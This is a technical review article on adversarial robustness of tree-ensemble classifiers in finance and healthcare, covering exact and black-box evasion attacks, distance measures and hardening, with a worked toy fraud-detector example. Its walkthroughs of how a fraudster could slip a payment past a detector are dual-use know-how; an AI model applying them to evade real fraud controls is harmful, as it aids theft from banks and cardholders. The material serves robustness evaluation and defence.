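# Adversarial robustness of tree-ensemble models in finance, healthcare and autonomous systems

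## Tree ensembles, why they are used, and what an adversarial input is

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the fields of a record. Tree ensembles usually work on tabular data, which has rows and named columns such as payment amount, income or blood pressure. Banks use them to screen card payments and score loan applicants, and they also appear in clinical risk scoring and in research on vehicle collision detection. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's decisions stay the same when someone deliberately alters the input, usually slightly, to change them.

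Research on such alterations began with images, where pixel changes too faint to notice could reverse a neural network's output. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that apply the idea to tabular data and found the work scattered across separate applications such as credit scoring, fraud detection and network intrusion. Many of the methods developed for images assume that a model's output varies smoothly with its input. Most of the distinctive features of attacking or defending a tree ensemble arise because its output does not vary smoothly.

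### From one tree to a sum of trees

A decision tree first tests one field of a record against a threshold, such as whether a payment exceeds €100. Records above the threshold follow one branch and the rest follow the other. Each record then goes through further tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. To build the tree, the training algorithm looks for the field and threshold that best separate the training records by outcome, such as fraudulent payments from honest ones. It splits the records there and repeats this on each part until it reaches a depth limit or has too few records left to split.

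A single tree has only as many possible outputs as it has leaves, and a modest change in the training data can change its whole structure, including the first split. A random forest addresses both problems by training many trees separately, each on a random sample of the records and fields, and averaging their outputs. If three trees give fraud probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the forest's output is 0.57.

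Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another. It starts from a constant guess, fits a small tree to the errors of that guess, adds a scaled-down version of the tree to the model, and then fits the next tree to the remaining errors. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common implementations. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum of the constant and the scaled trees is a score F on the log-odds scale. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns this score into a probability, so a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

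A toy fraud detector with three trees and two fields, the amount of a payment and the minutes since the card's previous payment, is enough to show the arithmetic. Its constant is −1.0, and the trees add the following:

- Tree 1 adds 1.2 if the amount exceeds €100, and −0.8 otherwise.
- Tree 2 adds −0.7 if at least 10 minutes have passed since the previous payment. If fewer have passed, it adds 0.9 for an amount over €60 and 0.3 for a smaller one.
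- Tree 3 adds 1.0 if the amount exceeds €250, and −0.2 otherwise.

Suppose a thief spends €120 four minutes after the last purchase. The score is −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.9, a fraud probability of 0.71, and a bank that blocks everything with a positive score blocks this payment. Since the trees contain only four distinct thresholds between them (three on the amount, one on the time), the whole behaviour of the model fits into a small table of scores, with probabilities in brackets:

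| Time since last payment | Up to €60 | Over €60, up to €100 | Over €100, up to €250 | Over €250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | −1.7 (0.15) | −1.1 (0.25) | 0.9 (0.71) | 2.1 (0.89) |
| 10 minutes or more | −2.7 (0.06) | −2.7 (0.06) | −0.7 (0.33) | 0.5 (0.62) |

Each cell is a rectangle in the plane of amount and time, and every payment inside a rectangle gets the same score, so €101 and €249 are scored alike. The score jumps at the edge. A payment made four minutes after the last one has a fraud probability of 0.25 at €100.00 and 0.71 at €100.01. With more fields, the rectangles become boxes in more dimensions. The output of any tree ensemble, forest or boosted, is constant inside boxes bounded by thresholds and changes only when the input crosses from one box to another.

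A production model has far more boxes than the toy example. Twenty fields with fifty thresholds each divide the space of possible records into a grid of up to 51^20 cells, more than 10^34, which is too many to list in a table. The standard attacks on neural networks compute the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input alters the output fastest, and move the input that way. These attacks don't work directly on a tree ensemble, because its gradient is zero inside a box and does not exist on an edge. An attacker has to search for a nearby box with the right score instead, and an exact search can take a great deal of computation when the ensemble is large.

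### How common they are

The best official figures on which kinds of model companies use come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Gradient boosting made up 32% of the use cases that firms reported. Transformers, the neural architecture behind today's language models, came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests and single decision trees. A third of respondents used AI for fraud detection, and a further 31% expected to do so within three years.

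These percentages cover only the 118 firms that replied, 50 of them UK banks, and not the whole sector. They also give every use case equal weight, so a model that screens every card payment at a large bank counts the same as a small internal tool. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low in materiality, meaning impact on the business and its customers, and 16% as high. Boosted trees were the most common type of model in the sample, but the Bank did not break down their 32% share by materiality, so it is unclear how much of the consequential work they did.

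The 32% figure is also from 2024, and the mix has shifted too much since then for it to be quoted as today's share. The fourth survey in the series is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of 196 respondents now use AI, up from 75%, and generative AI accounts for 56% of the systems they reported. That would leave 44% for all other systems, including tree ensembles. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose networks on which generative AI rests, made up 17% of use cases.

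A smaller share need not mean fewer tree-based models. In 2024 the median firm had 9 use cases and expected to have 21 within three years. If a bank has three boosted models among nine systems and keeps all three while its total grows to 21, their share falls from 33% to 14%. Another reason for caution about the trend is that, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two editions, and most of the detailed 2026 findings rest on 105 full responses.

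International figures suggest that classical machine learning and generative AI coexist in finance. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts adoption of classical machine learning at 75%, slightly ahead of generative AI at 71%. This is only indirect evidence of tree use, because "classical machine learning" also includes linear models and clustering. The evidence for medicine is even thinner. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, name healthcare and finance as fields where trees and tree ensembles remain prominent choices, but they give no count.

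### Whether the reasons hold up

For some years, good evidence supported the usual argument for tree ensembles, that they are the most accurate models for tabular data. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree ensembles outperformed the neural networks of the time on medium-sized tables of around 10,000 records. That result is now out of date because trees also have to compete with tabular foundation models. These are neural networks pretrained on many tables, and given labelled rows from a new table, they can make predictions for its unlabelled rows without further training.

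*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues at Morgan Stanley, 2026) starts from the premise that three such models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, "match or surpass specialized models" on tabular prediction. The paper reports mean accuracies over 49 classification data sets of 0.854 for TabPFNv2, 0.860 for Mitra and 0.864 for TabICLv2. These figures compare the networks only with one another, not with a well-tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model, so the premise is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. It is still reason enough, in 2026, not to assume that trees are the most accurate model available for a table of moderate size.

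The argument that trees need less computation is stronger. Gerlach and colleagues attribute the continued use of trees to efficient training and prediction, and to their suitability where data are scarce. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth six needs at most 3,000 comparisons and 500 additions to score a payment, whereas TabICLv2 has about 26 million parameters in its main transformer alone. The foundation models also use the labelled rows whenever they predict. Biloš and colleagues found that the output of TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among those rows, and that of TabICLv2 like a comparison with the average row of each class. Even if both kinds of model were equally accurate on a benchmark, computation would still matter for a payment system that has to answer in a fraction of a second and has millions of past transactions to learn from. The advantage of trees shrinks when they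 must be robust, since Gerlach and colleagues report that training trees to resist attack takes more computation than ordinary training, and proving the result robust can take much more.

Trees also handle mixed fields fairly well. A threshold test depends only on the order of the values, so training splits the records the same way whether an amount is in euros, in cents or on a logarithmic scale. XGBoost and LightGBM can also learn a default branch for missing values. Unordered categories, such as the type of merchant, are harder to handle. Some implementations split on them directly, but a common shortcut is to number them, which imposes an order that the categories do not have. Gerlach and colleagues did this in their own experiments and acknowledge that it puts categories that ought to be equally far apart at varying distances along a line. This is often harmless for prediction but less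 so for a study of attacks, because "a small change" to category 7 now means category 6 or 8, regardless of what those categories represent.

Interpretability, as people usually state it, is the weakest of the four reasons. A single tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, and a loan officer can read it off a page. A thousand trees of depth six have up to 64,000 leaves, and each decision is the sum of a thousand numbers, one from a path through each tree. A person can inspect each step but can't take in the whole. In practice, firms run a second method that estimates how much each field contributed. The Bank of England found in 2024 that 81% of firms using AI employed some explainability method; 72% used feature importance, a general ranking of the fields, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a particular prediction among its fields. Those percentages cover every type of model,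 not only trees. But gradient boosting was the most common type among these firms, and they would have less need of such tools if they could read boosted ensembles directly. The tools can also be manipulated.

### Changing the input, changing the training data

The thief with the €120 payment has two easy ways past the toy detector. Spending €100 instead lowers the score from 0.9 to −1.1, and waiting six more minutes lowers it to −0.7. Either is an evasion attack, a change made to a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered payment is an adversarial input. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example with an even smaller change, in which a fraudulent transaction passes as legitimate when its amount goes from 100 to 101 euros. In a tree ensemble, one euro can be enough if a threshold lies between the two amounts.

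Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data. For example, the attacker might get fraudulent payments into the records with an "honest" label, so that the trained trees have thresholds and leaf values that suit the attacker. The distinction is somewhat less clear for tabular foundation models, where the labelled rows are part of the input at prediction time. Evasion is the main concern in what follows, and the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers only evasion.

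How hard it is to evade a model depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including every threshold and leaf value in a tree ensemble. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat this as the worst case, and it is the natural setting for proving a model safe, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Sometimes the output is a score, which shows whether a change helped even when the attack has not yet succeeded. Often it is only a decision, as when a thief tries a stolen card and learns only whether the payment went through. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or some of its training data.

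An attacker who cannot query the target model freely may train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the resulting inputs on the target. This is a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Hybrid attacks start from the substitute and refine the result with a few queries to the target. The number of queries matters because real systems limit them, and a run of declined payments is likely to get a card blocked.

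Knowing the model does not help an attacker who cannot make the required change. Dyrmishi and colleagues group the obstacles by type. Some fields are immutable, such as a patient's blood group or an applicant's date of birth. Every field has a legal range and type, so an age of 34.7 or a nonexistent merchant type would fail a basic data check. Fields can also depend on one another, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. A feasible attack is an adversarial input that satisfies all these constraints and changes only fields the attacker controls. In the toy detector, both fields are mutable, but not equally. The thief can increase the time since the last payment by waiting longer, but cannot reduce it. The thief can always lower the amount, but this costs the thief money.

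### Measuring the size of a change

The literature mostly uses four measures of how small a change is. Here δ denotes the list of changes to each field. The L0 distance is the number of fields that change, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squares), and L∞ is the largest change to any single field. An attacker's perturbation budget is a cap on one of these distances, usually written ε, or on the money or effort the attack takes. The minimal evasion distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that flips the decision.

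Which distance one picks affects the answer as well as the units. Suppose the thief wants to spend €300, four minutes after the last purchase, for a score of 2.1. Waiting until ten minutes have passed is not enough (0.5), and neither is cutting the amount to €250 (0.9). Two routes do work:

| Change to the €300 payment | New score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the amount to €100 | −1.1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
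| Cut it to €250 and wait 6 minutes | −0.7 | 2 | 56 | 50.4 | 50 |

The first route is the smaller change by L0, but the second is much smaller by the other three measures. A model hardened against many small changes may therefore remain vulnerable to one large change in a single field, which may be easier for a thief to make.

The table also adds euros to minutes, which makes sense only once the fields are on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which attack counts as smaller. The €120 payment passes after a cut of €20 or a wait of six minutes. If amounts run from 0 to €1,000 and times from 0 to 60 minutes, the cut is 0.02 of its range and the wait is 0.1, so the cut is the smaller attack. If the time field runs to a full day instead, the same wait is 0.004 of its range and becomes the smaller attack, even though the trees are identical. Scale does not affect ordinary training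 of a tree ensemble, as the earlier arithmetic on thresholds implies, but every statement about the ensemble's robustness depends on it.

For the same reason, a budget taken from one data set means little on another. Gerlach and colleagues note that researchers have generally chosen ε arbitrarily. They propose setting it to the L∞ budget at which an ordinary random forest loses about 10% of its accuracy. They searched for this budget on forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from three to nine. It was around 0.03 on Adult, a collection of census records, and between 0.0001 and 0.0002 on IEEE-CIS, a card-fraud data set, which is about two hundred times smaller. On the larger or more complex tables, the budget tended to fall as the trees got deeper. This fits the geometry, since deeper trees can cut the space into finer boxes and leave an edge closer to any given record. Adding more trees had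 little or no effect once there were enough of them. The experiment let fields move freely within the budget, so it measures sensitivity to numerical changes but not how many of those changes a fraudster could carry out.

Two inputs can also be close in distance but differ in meaning. A small enough change to the pixels in a picture of a cat still leaves a picture of a cat. In a loan file, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, switching "employed" to "unemployed" has an L0 distance of one but describes a different applicant, whom the lender may be right to refuse. If the correct answer changes along with the record, a change in the model's decision is not an error. The thief's payment is a clearer case, because a fraudulent purchase of €100 is as fraudulent as one of €300.

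### What counts as success

Definitions of robustness differ in whether they depend on the true label. Dyrmishi and colleagues define an adversarial input as one that the model gets wrong, judged against the true label. Gerlach and colleagues call a model ε-robust on a record if no change within the budget ε alters its original decision, whether or not that decision was right. A detector that approves every payment is perfectly robust by this second definition, because its decision never changes. Proofs of robustness normally concern the stability of a decision, so they are of little use unless the model's ordinary accuracy is also known.

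Reports of attacks often give the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted adversarial inputs that the model misclassifies, and robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 records correctly, and an attack within the budget flips 90 of those. The success rate is 10% and robust accuracy is 90% if only the 900 are counted. Robust accuracy is 81% if all 1,000 are counted and the original mistakes remain mistakes. Dyrmishi and colleagues observe that the two rates add up to 100% only if the model originally classified every input the attacker starts from correctly, so anyone comparing papers has to check which inputs each attack started from.

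Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is right 99.8% of the time. Suppose a better model flags 600 payments, 150 of them fraudulent. Its recall, the share of fraud it catches, is 75%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are justified, is 25%. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest payments it flags, is only about 0.45% (450 of 99,800), yet it raises three false alarms for every true one.

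All three figures depend on the cut-off, the score above which the bank raises an alarm. To judge a model across all cut-offs, analysts draw a curve and measure the area under it. The PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC of about the share of fraud in the data (0.002 here), and a perfect ranking gives 1. The more familiar AUC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, and random guessing gives 0.5. Most of the AUC curve covers false-positive rates that no bank would tolerate, so some studies report a partial AUC, which is the area over a narrow range, such as false-positive rates below 1%, often rescaled so that a perfect model scores 1.

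An evasion attack, by contrast, targets one particular cut-off. If the bank in the toy example blocked only payments with a score above 1.0, the thief's €120 purchase would go through unaltered, and the thief would only have to reduce the €300 purchase to €250.

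## Computing the smallest change that flips a decision

A table of scores is enough to find the smallest change that evades the toy fraud detector, but a production ensemble requires an algorithm. Attackers need one, as do analysts who want to know how close the model's decisions are to flipping. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) gave an exact method. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) still described it as the one researchers use most often.

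Let c be the classifier, x the original record and d a distance. The optimal evasion problem is to find a record x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The value of d at the solution is the minimal evasion distance of x. Kantchelian and colleagues solve the problem for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, and for a version of L0 in which each field has its own weight. The definition does not restrict x′ to records that an attacker could produce, so a real attacker, who has fewer options, needs a change at least as large as this distance.

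### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even a simpler task, finding any input to which the ensemble gives a positive score, is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof translates 3-SAT, a hard problem, into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A, or not B, or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. Each letter becomes a field, where a value above 0.5 means "true", and each clause becomes a tree. The example clause is false only when A is false, B is true and C is false, so its tree tests the three letters in turn and has a single path for that case. The leaf at the end of that path holds minus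 the number of clauses, and every other leaf holds +1.

With 13 clauses, a choice that satisfies them all scores 13, and a choice that breaks any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. A positive score is therefore possible only if the formula has a solution, so a program that could always find a positive score quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This is a worst-case result, and the ensembles in the proof are artificial. In practice, an attacker usually already has a record of the other class, such as a payment that the bank approved, so a solution is known to exist. The hard part is showing that nothing closer works. The problem is also easy for some restricted models. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) cites fast exact methods for single trees and for boosted trees of depth one. With a single tree, one can measure the distance from x to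 each leaf's box and take the nearest leaf with the other label. With hundreds of trees, the attacker has to pick one leaf from each, and in most combinations the leaves' boxes don't all overlap, so no input can reach every chosen leaf.

### Writing the trees as equations

Kantchelian and colleagues express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. This kind of program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi try values for the whole-number variables and abandon any line of search that can't beat the best solution found so far.

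The paper's example is a single tree with two fields, x0 and x1. The root tests whether x0 is below 2. If it is, the tree then tests whether x0 is below 1, and the leaf scores are −2 for yes and +1 for no. If x0 is 2 or more, the tree tests whether x1 is below 1, and the leaf scores are −1 for yes and +2 for no. The record x = (0, 3) scores −2. To evade the model, the altered record x′ must score at least zero.

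The program has a predicate variable for each test, equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. The variable p0 stands for "x0 below 2", p1 for "x0 below 1" and p2 for "x1 below 1". When the same test occurs in several trees, they share one variable, which keeps the trees consistent. Each leaf also has a leaf variable, l1 to l4 from left to right, equal to 1 if x′ reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The fraud detector from the previous section would need four predicate variables and seven leaf variables.

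The constraints make these variables behave like a tree:

- A number below 1 is also below 2, so p1 ≤ p0.
- The record reaches exactly one leaf, so l1 + l2 + l3 + l4 = 1.
- At the root, l1 + l2 = p0 = 1 − (l3 + l4). If the test is true, the active leaf is on the left.
- At the lower tests, l1 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − l2 and l3 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − l4. These are inequalities because a record may never arrive at a given lower test.
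- The label has to flip, so −2l1 + l2 − l3 + 2l4 ≥ 0.

The smallest distance depends only on which interval between thresholds each value in x′ falls in, because the smallest change keeps the original value if it is already in the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest edge. For x0 = 0, the smallest squared change is 0 if x0 stays below 1, 1 if it moves to between 1 and 2, and 4 if it moves to 2 or beyond. The expression 4 − 3p0 − p1 gives these values. For x1 = 3, the smallest squared change is 0 unless x1 drops below 1, which makes it 4, so the term is 4p2. The value actually has to end slightly under 1, and the implementation uses a margin of 0.0001. The objective for squared L2 is therefore 4 − 3p0 − p1 + 4p2, and for L0 it is 1 − p1 + p2.

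With only four leaves, a table can take the place of the solver:

| Leaf | Where x′ must lie | p0, p1, p2 | Score | Squared L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | x0 below 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| l2 | x0 from 1 to below 2 | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| l3 | x0 at least 2, x1 below 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 8 | 2 |
| l4 | x0 at least 2, x1 at least 1 | 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 4 | 1 |

The flip constraint rules out l1 and l3. Of the other two leaves, l2 requires the smaller change, and the solution is x′ = (1, 3), which changes one field, at a squared L2 distance of 1 from the original input. Under L0 the two leaves tie, since both require a change to x0 alone, so a solver could return (2, 3) instead. For L∞ the program has one more variable, b, which must be at least as large as the change in every field, and the solver minimises b.

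The same program can also exclude some impossible records. Suppose a table stores the type of merchant as K yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be 1. If p_i is 1 when column i is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, requiring the p_i to add up to K − 1 keeps x′ valid. If the attacker can't change a field, an analyst could keep it constant by fixing its predicate variables at their original values. The program grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble, but the time needed to solve it can grow far faster.

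### Handwritten digits, and a first attempt at hardening

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on images rather than tabular records. The models had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 784 grey-scale pixels each. They used 11,876 images to train seven models, including 1,000 boosted trees of depth four (0.25% test error), a random forest of 80 trees (0.20%), a small neural network and a support vector machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images. They computed the minimal evasion distance, or their best estimate of it, for 100 test images that all the models classified correctly.

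The two tree ensembles were the least robust models on every distance. They were as accurate as the best of the other models, yet tiny changes in L1 or L2 distance made them classify a 6 as a 2. The researchers had no exact method for the neural network and the support vector machine, so they used gradient descent and greedy search, which may have missed smaller changes and made those two models look more robust than they are. But they computed the smallest changes exactly for the linear models and a combination of linear classifiers, and the tree ensembles were easier to evade than those too.

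This early result covers one pair of digits and is weak evidence of how a credit model would compare with a neural network on the same loan files. Fields in a loan file can't vary independently and by any amount, as pixels can. But a credit model, too, can be highly accurate on ordinary inputs and still have very small evasion distances.

The exact method is too slow to produce adversarial inputs by the million, so the same paper gives a faster, approximate method for L0, a form of coordinate descent. At each step it makes the single-field change that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and it repeats this until the label flips. To find the best change without trying every threshold on the whole ensemble, it runs each tree on a record that matches the current one except for one field, which may take any value. It drops a branch as soon as the path would require a second field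 to change. At each leaf it reaches, it notes the field, the range of values and the effect on the score, then adds up the effects across trees.

This search counts how many fields change and ignores how far each one moves. For the €300 payment from the previous section, it would cut the amount to €60 or less because that gives the lowest score, although cutting it to €100 would be enough to flip the decision.

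The researchers used the search in a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image, making the changes that most damaged the current model, as far as the search could find. They then fitted the new tree to both the original images and the altered ones, which kept their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model was trained on more than 11 million altered images. The trees had to be deepened from four levels to six. On 1,990 test images, the hardened model's error was 0.20%, against 0.25% for the ordinary one, a difference of about one image.

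The hardened model resisted L0 changes better than any of the others, but it did significantly worse against L1, L2 and L∞ changes than the boosted trees it was meant to improve on. The second finding is safer because of how the hardened model was measured. The solver could not finish on it within a day, so the researchers reported the smallest evasion found after an hour, and a longer search could only have found smaller ones. The true gain on L0 may therefore be smaller than reported, while the losses on the other distances can only be larger. Training against attacks that make large changes to a few pixels did not protect against small changes spread over many pixels. Later methods mostly build robustness into the choice of thresholds instead.

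### When a failed attack proves nothing

An attacker who can see a model's scores but not the model itself can use the ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) attack to estimate the gradient from queries. The attack changes one field slightly and divides the resulting change in the model's error by the size of the step. It repeats this for every other field, then moves all of them in whichever direction seems to increase the error.

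ZOO fails on the toy detector because the score is constant inside each box. Raising the €120 payment to €121 leaves its score at 0.9, which gives ZOO no direction in which to change the amount, although cutting it by €20 would get the payment past the detector. An analyst who ran only ZOO would see every attack fail and might call the detector robust.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured how misleading this can be. They trained XGBoost models and random forests on four security data sets, one of phishing websites and three of network traffic. Each attack could change every field by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over limits from zero to 0.3 standard deviations.

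They compared ZOO with two attacks that do not estimate the slope of the score. Square Attack changes several randomly chosen fields at once, keeps the change if the model's error grows, and tries again. These changes are large enough to cross thresholds. HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions. It finds a point on the boundary between the two labels by binary search, samples points around it to estimate the boundary's direction, and moves to a boundary point closer to the original input.

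| Data set | Model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
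| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

On the phishing data, the same XGBoost model scores 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO used about 980 queries per record at each budget and Square Attack only 150, so a shortage of queries doesn't explain the difference. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 also left the XGBoost index unchanged on this data set. Across five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every data set.

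ZOO did somewhat better against the forests, which Rajhans and Khawarey attribute to smoother boundaries. A forest's output is also constant inside each box, so the two kinds of model can differ only in degree. Their phishing forest had trees up to twelve levels deep, compared with six for XGBoost, and the deeper trees probably made the boxes smaller, so that more of ZOO's nudges happened to cross an edge.

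A single attack is not a reliable measure of robustness. HopSkipJump was nearly as effective as Square Attack on the phishing forest but had little effect on the UNSW-NB15 forest, where even ZOO was more effective. HopSkipJump's results are also based on 120 records per model, compared with 300 for the other attacks. An attack can show that a model is vulnerable, but when it fails, another might still succeed, so ruling out every attack requires a proof.

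The low figures also don't predict what criminals would achieve. The attacks could change every field freely, but the paper describes the phishing fields as having only two or three possible values. Adding a fraction of a standard deviation to a yes-or-no field gives a record that no website could produce, so 0.362 is weak evidence of how often a real phishing site would get through. The attacks can still be compared with each other, because all of them had the same freedom.

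### Searching with decisions alone

Dyrmishi and colleagues consider black-box attacks the more common kind in practice. An attacker who sees only decisions learns even less from small input changes than one who sees scores, because the output doesn't change until the input crosses a decision boundary.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) measures how far a record must move in a given direction before the decision flips. This distance usually changes gradually as the direction turns, even when the model's output changes in jumps, so an attacker can still search for the direction in which it is shortest.

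The attack measures the distance to the decision boundary with a coarse search, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Suppose the thief lowers the €120 payment in steps of €15. The bank blocks €105 and approves €90, so the boundary lies in between. The bank then approves €97.50 and blocks €101.25, and a few more tries place the boundary at €100. Next, the attack changes the search direction slightly at random and measures the distance again. It averages 20 such comparisons and uses the result to move towards directions with shorter distances. Against boosted trees, Cheng and colleagues found adversarial inputs with imperceptible changes within 30,000 queries. Their proof that the method converges assumes a smooth boundary, which a tree ensemble doesn't have.

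*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces the number of queries. In each new direction, it makes a single query to learn whether the boundary is nearer or farther, rather than measuring the distance. It still needs thousands of queries, which a thief with one stolen card could not make.

All of these methods improve a solution in small steps, and on trees they can get stuck. Suppose a search on the thief's €300 payment has reached €100 after four minutes, at an L1 distance of 200. A payment of €250 after ten minutes is a closer solution, but to reach it the search would first have to change the time to ten minutes with the amount still at €100, which raises the distance to 206. A method that accepts only improvements therefore stops at €100 after four minutes.

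To address such dead ends, *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) runs the attack from many starting points, drops the least promising runs at intervals, and uses the results so far to choose new starting points. It found better solutions than existing attacks, with about a tenth of the queries that plain random restarts took.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent label-only attack, designed for tables with both numbers and categories. The attack ranks the fields by their estimated Shapley values (SHAP) and changes the influential ones until the label flips. It then uses binary search to narrow down the boundary, and moves fields back towards their original values one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong. On a credit card approval data set, the researchers report success rates of 95.84% against XGBoost and 95.92% against a random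 forest.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the results table gives no perturbation sizes. Without a limit on the size of the changes, a high success rate means little, since changing enough of a declined application will get it approved. The average number of iterations on this data set was 10, the maximum allowed, so every attempt ran to the limit. The claim that the method needs only labels is also doubtful, because computing SHAP values normally requires the model's scores or internal structure. The paper doesn't include this step in its query count.

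### Using the structure of the trees

An attacker who knows the trees can use a better method than walking along the decision boundary. The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues describes a record by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. The attack starts from any record with the wrong label. It checks the lists that differ from the current one in a single tree and discards any whose leaves have boxes that don't overlap. Among the remaining lists that still give the wrong label, it moves to the one whose box of overlap is closest to the original record. It stops when no such move brings it closer.

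Changing one leaf can change several fields at once, so the leaf-tuple attack can escape from places where a search over one field at a time would stop. On MNIST, the one-field search ended at an average L2 distance of 0.229 and the leaf-tuple attack at 0.108. The attack can still get stuck. In the toy detector, it would also stop at €100 after four minutes, because the better payment of €250 after ten minutes falls in a different leaf in two of the three trees. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the attack from 20 random starting points and keep the best result. In the toy detector, the attack would reach the right answer in at most one move from any approved payment made after ten minutes or more.

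They compared it with the exact method, with HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, and with Cube, a random search much like Square Attack. The table gives average L∞ distances on ordinary boosted trees, with every field scaled from 0 to 1. It also gives the time per record for the first two methods.

| Data set | Exact method | Leaf-tuple attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 (0.013 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
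| Diabetes | 0.056 (0.084 s) | 0.059 (0.002 s) | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.038 s) | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.036 s) | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| MNIST | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.237 s) | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |

On the two small medical tables, the exact method takes less than a tenth of a second, so there is little reason to use anything else. On HIGGS it takes 52 minutes per record, and the leaf-tuple attack gets practically the same answer about 87,000 times faster. The leaf-tuple attack is white-box, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT have no access to the trees, so the last two columns don't show that those two methods are badly designed. But an analyst who uses them to judge robustness can greatly overestimate it. On MNIST, the smallest change HopSkipJump finds is more than eight times the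 true minimum, and the leaf-tuple attack finds one about twice the minimum.

Analysts may need adversarial inputs for thousands of records to estimate robust accuracy or generate training data. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that these inputs tend to change the same few fields. They generated 10,000 adversarial inputs on two data sets, and fewer than 10% of the fields changed in more than 5% of those inputs.

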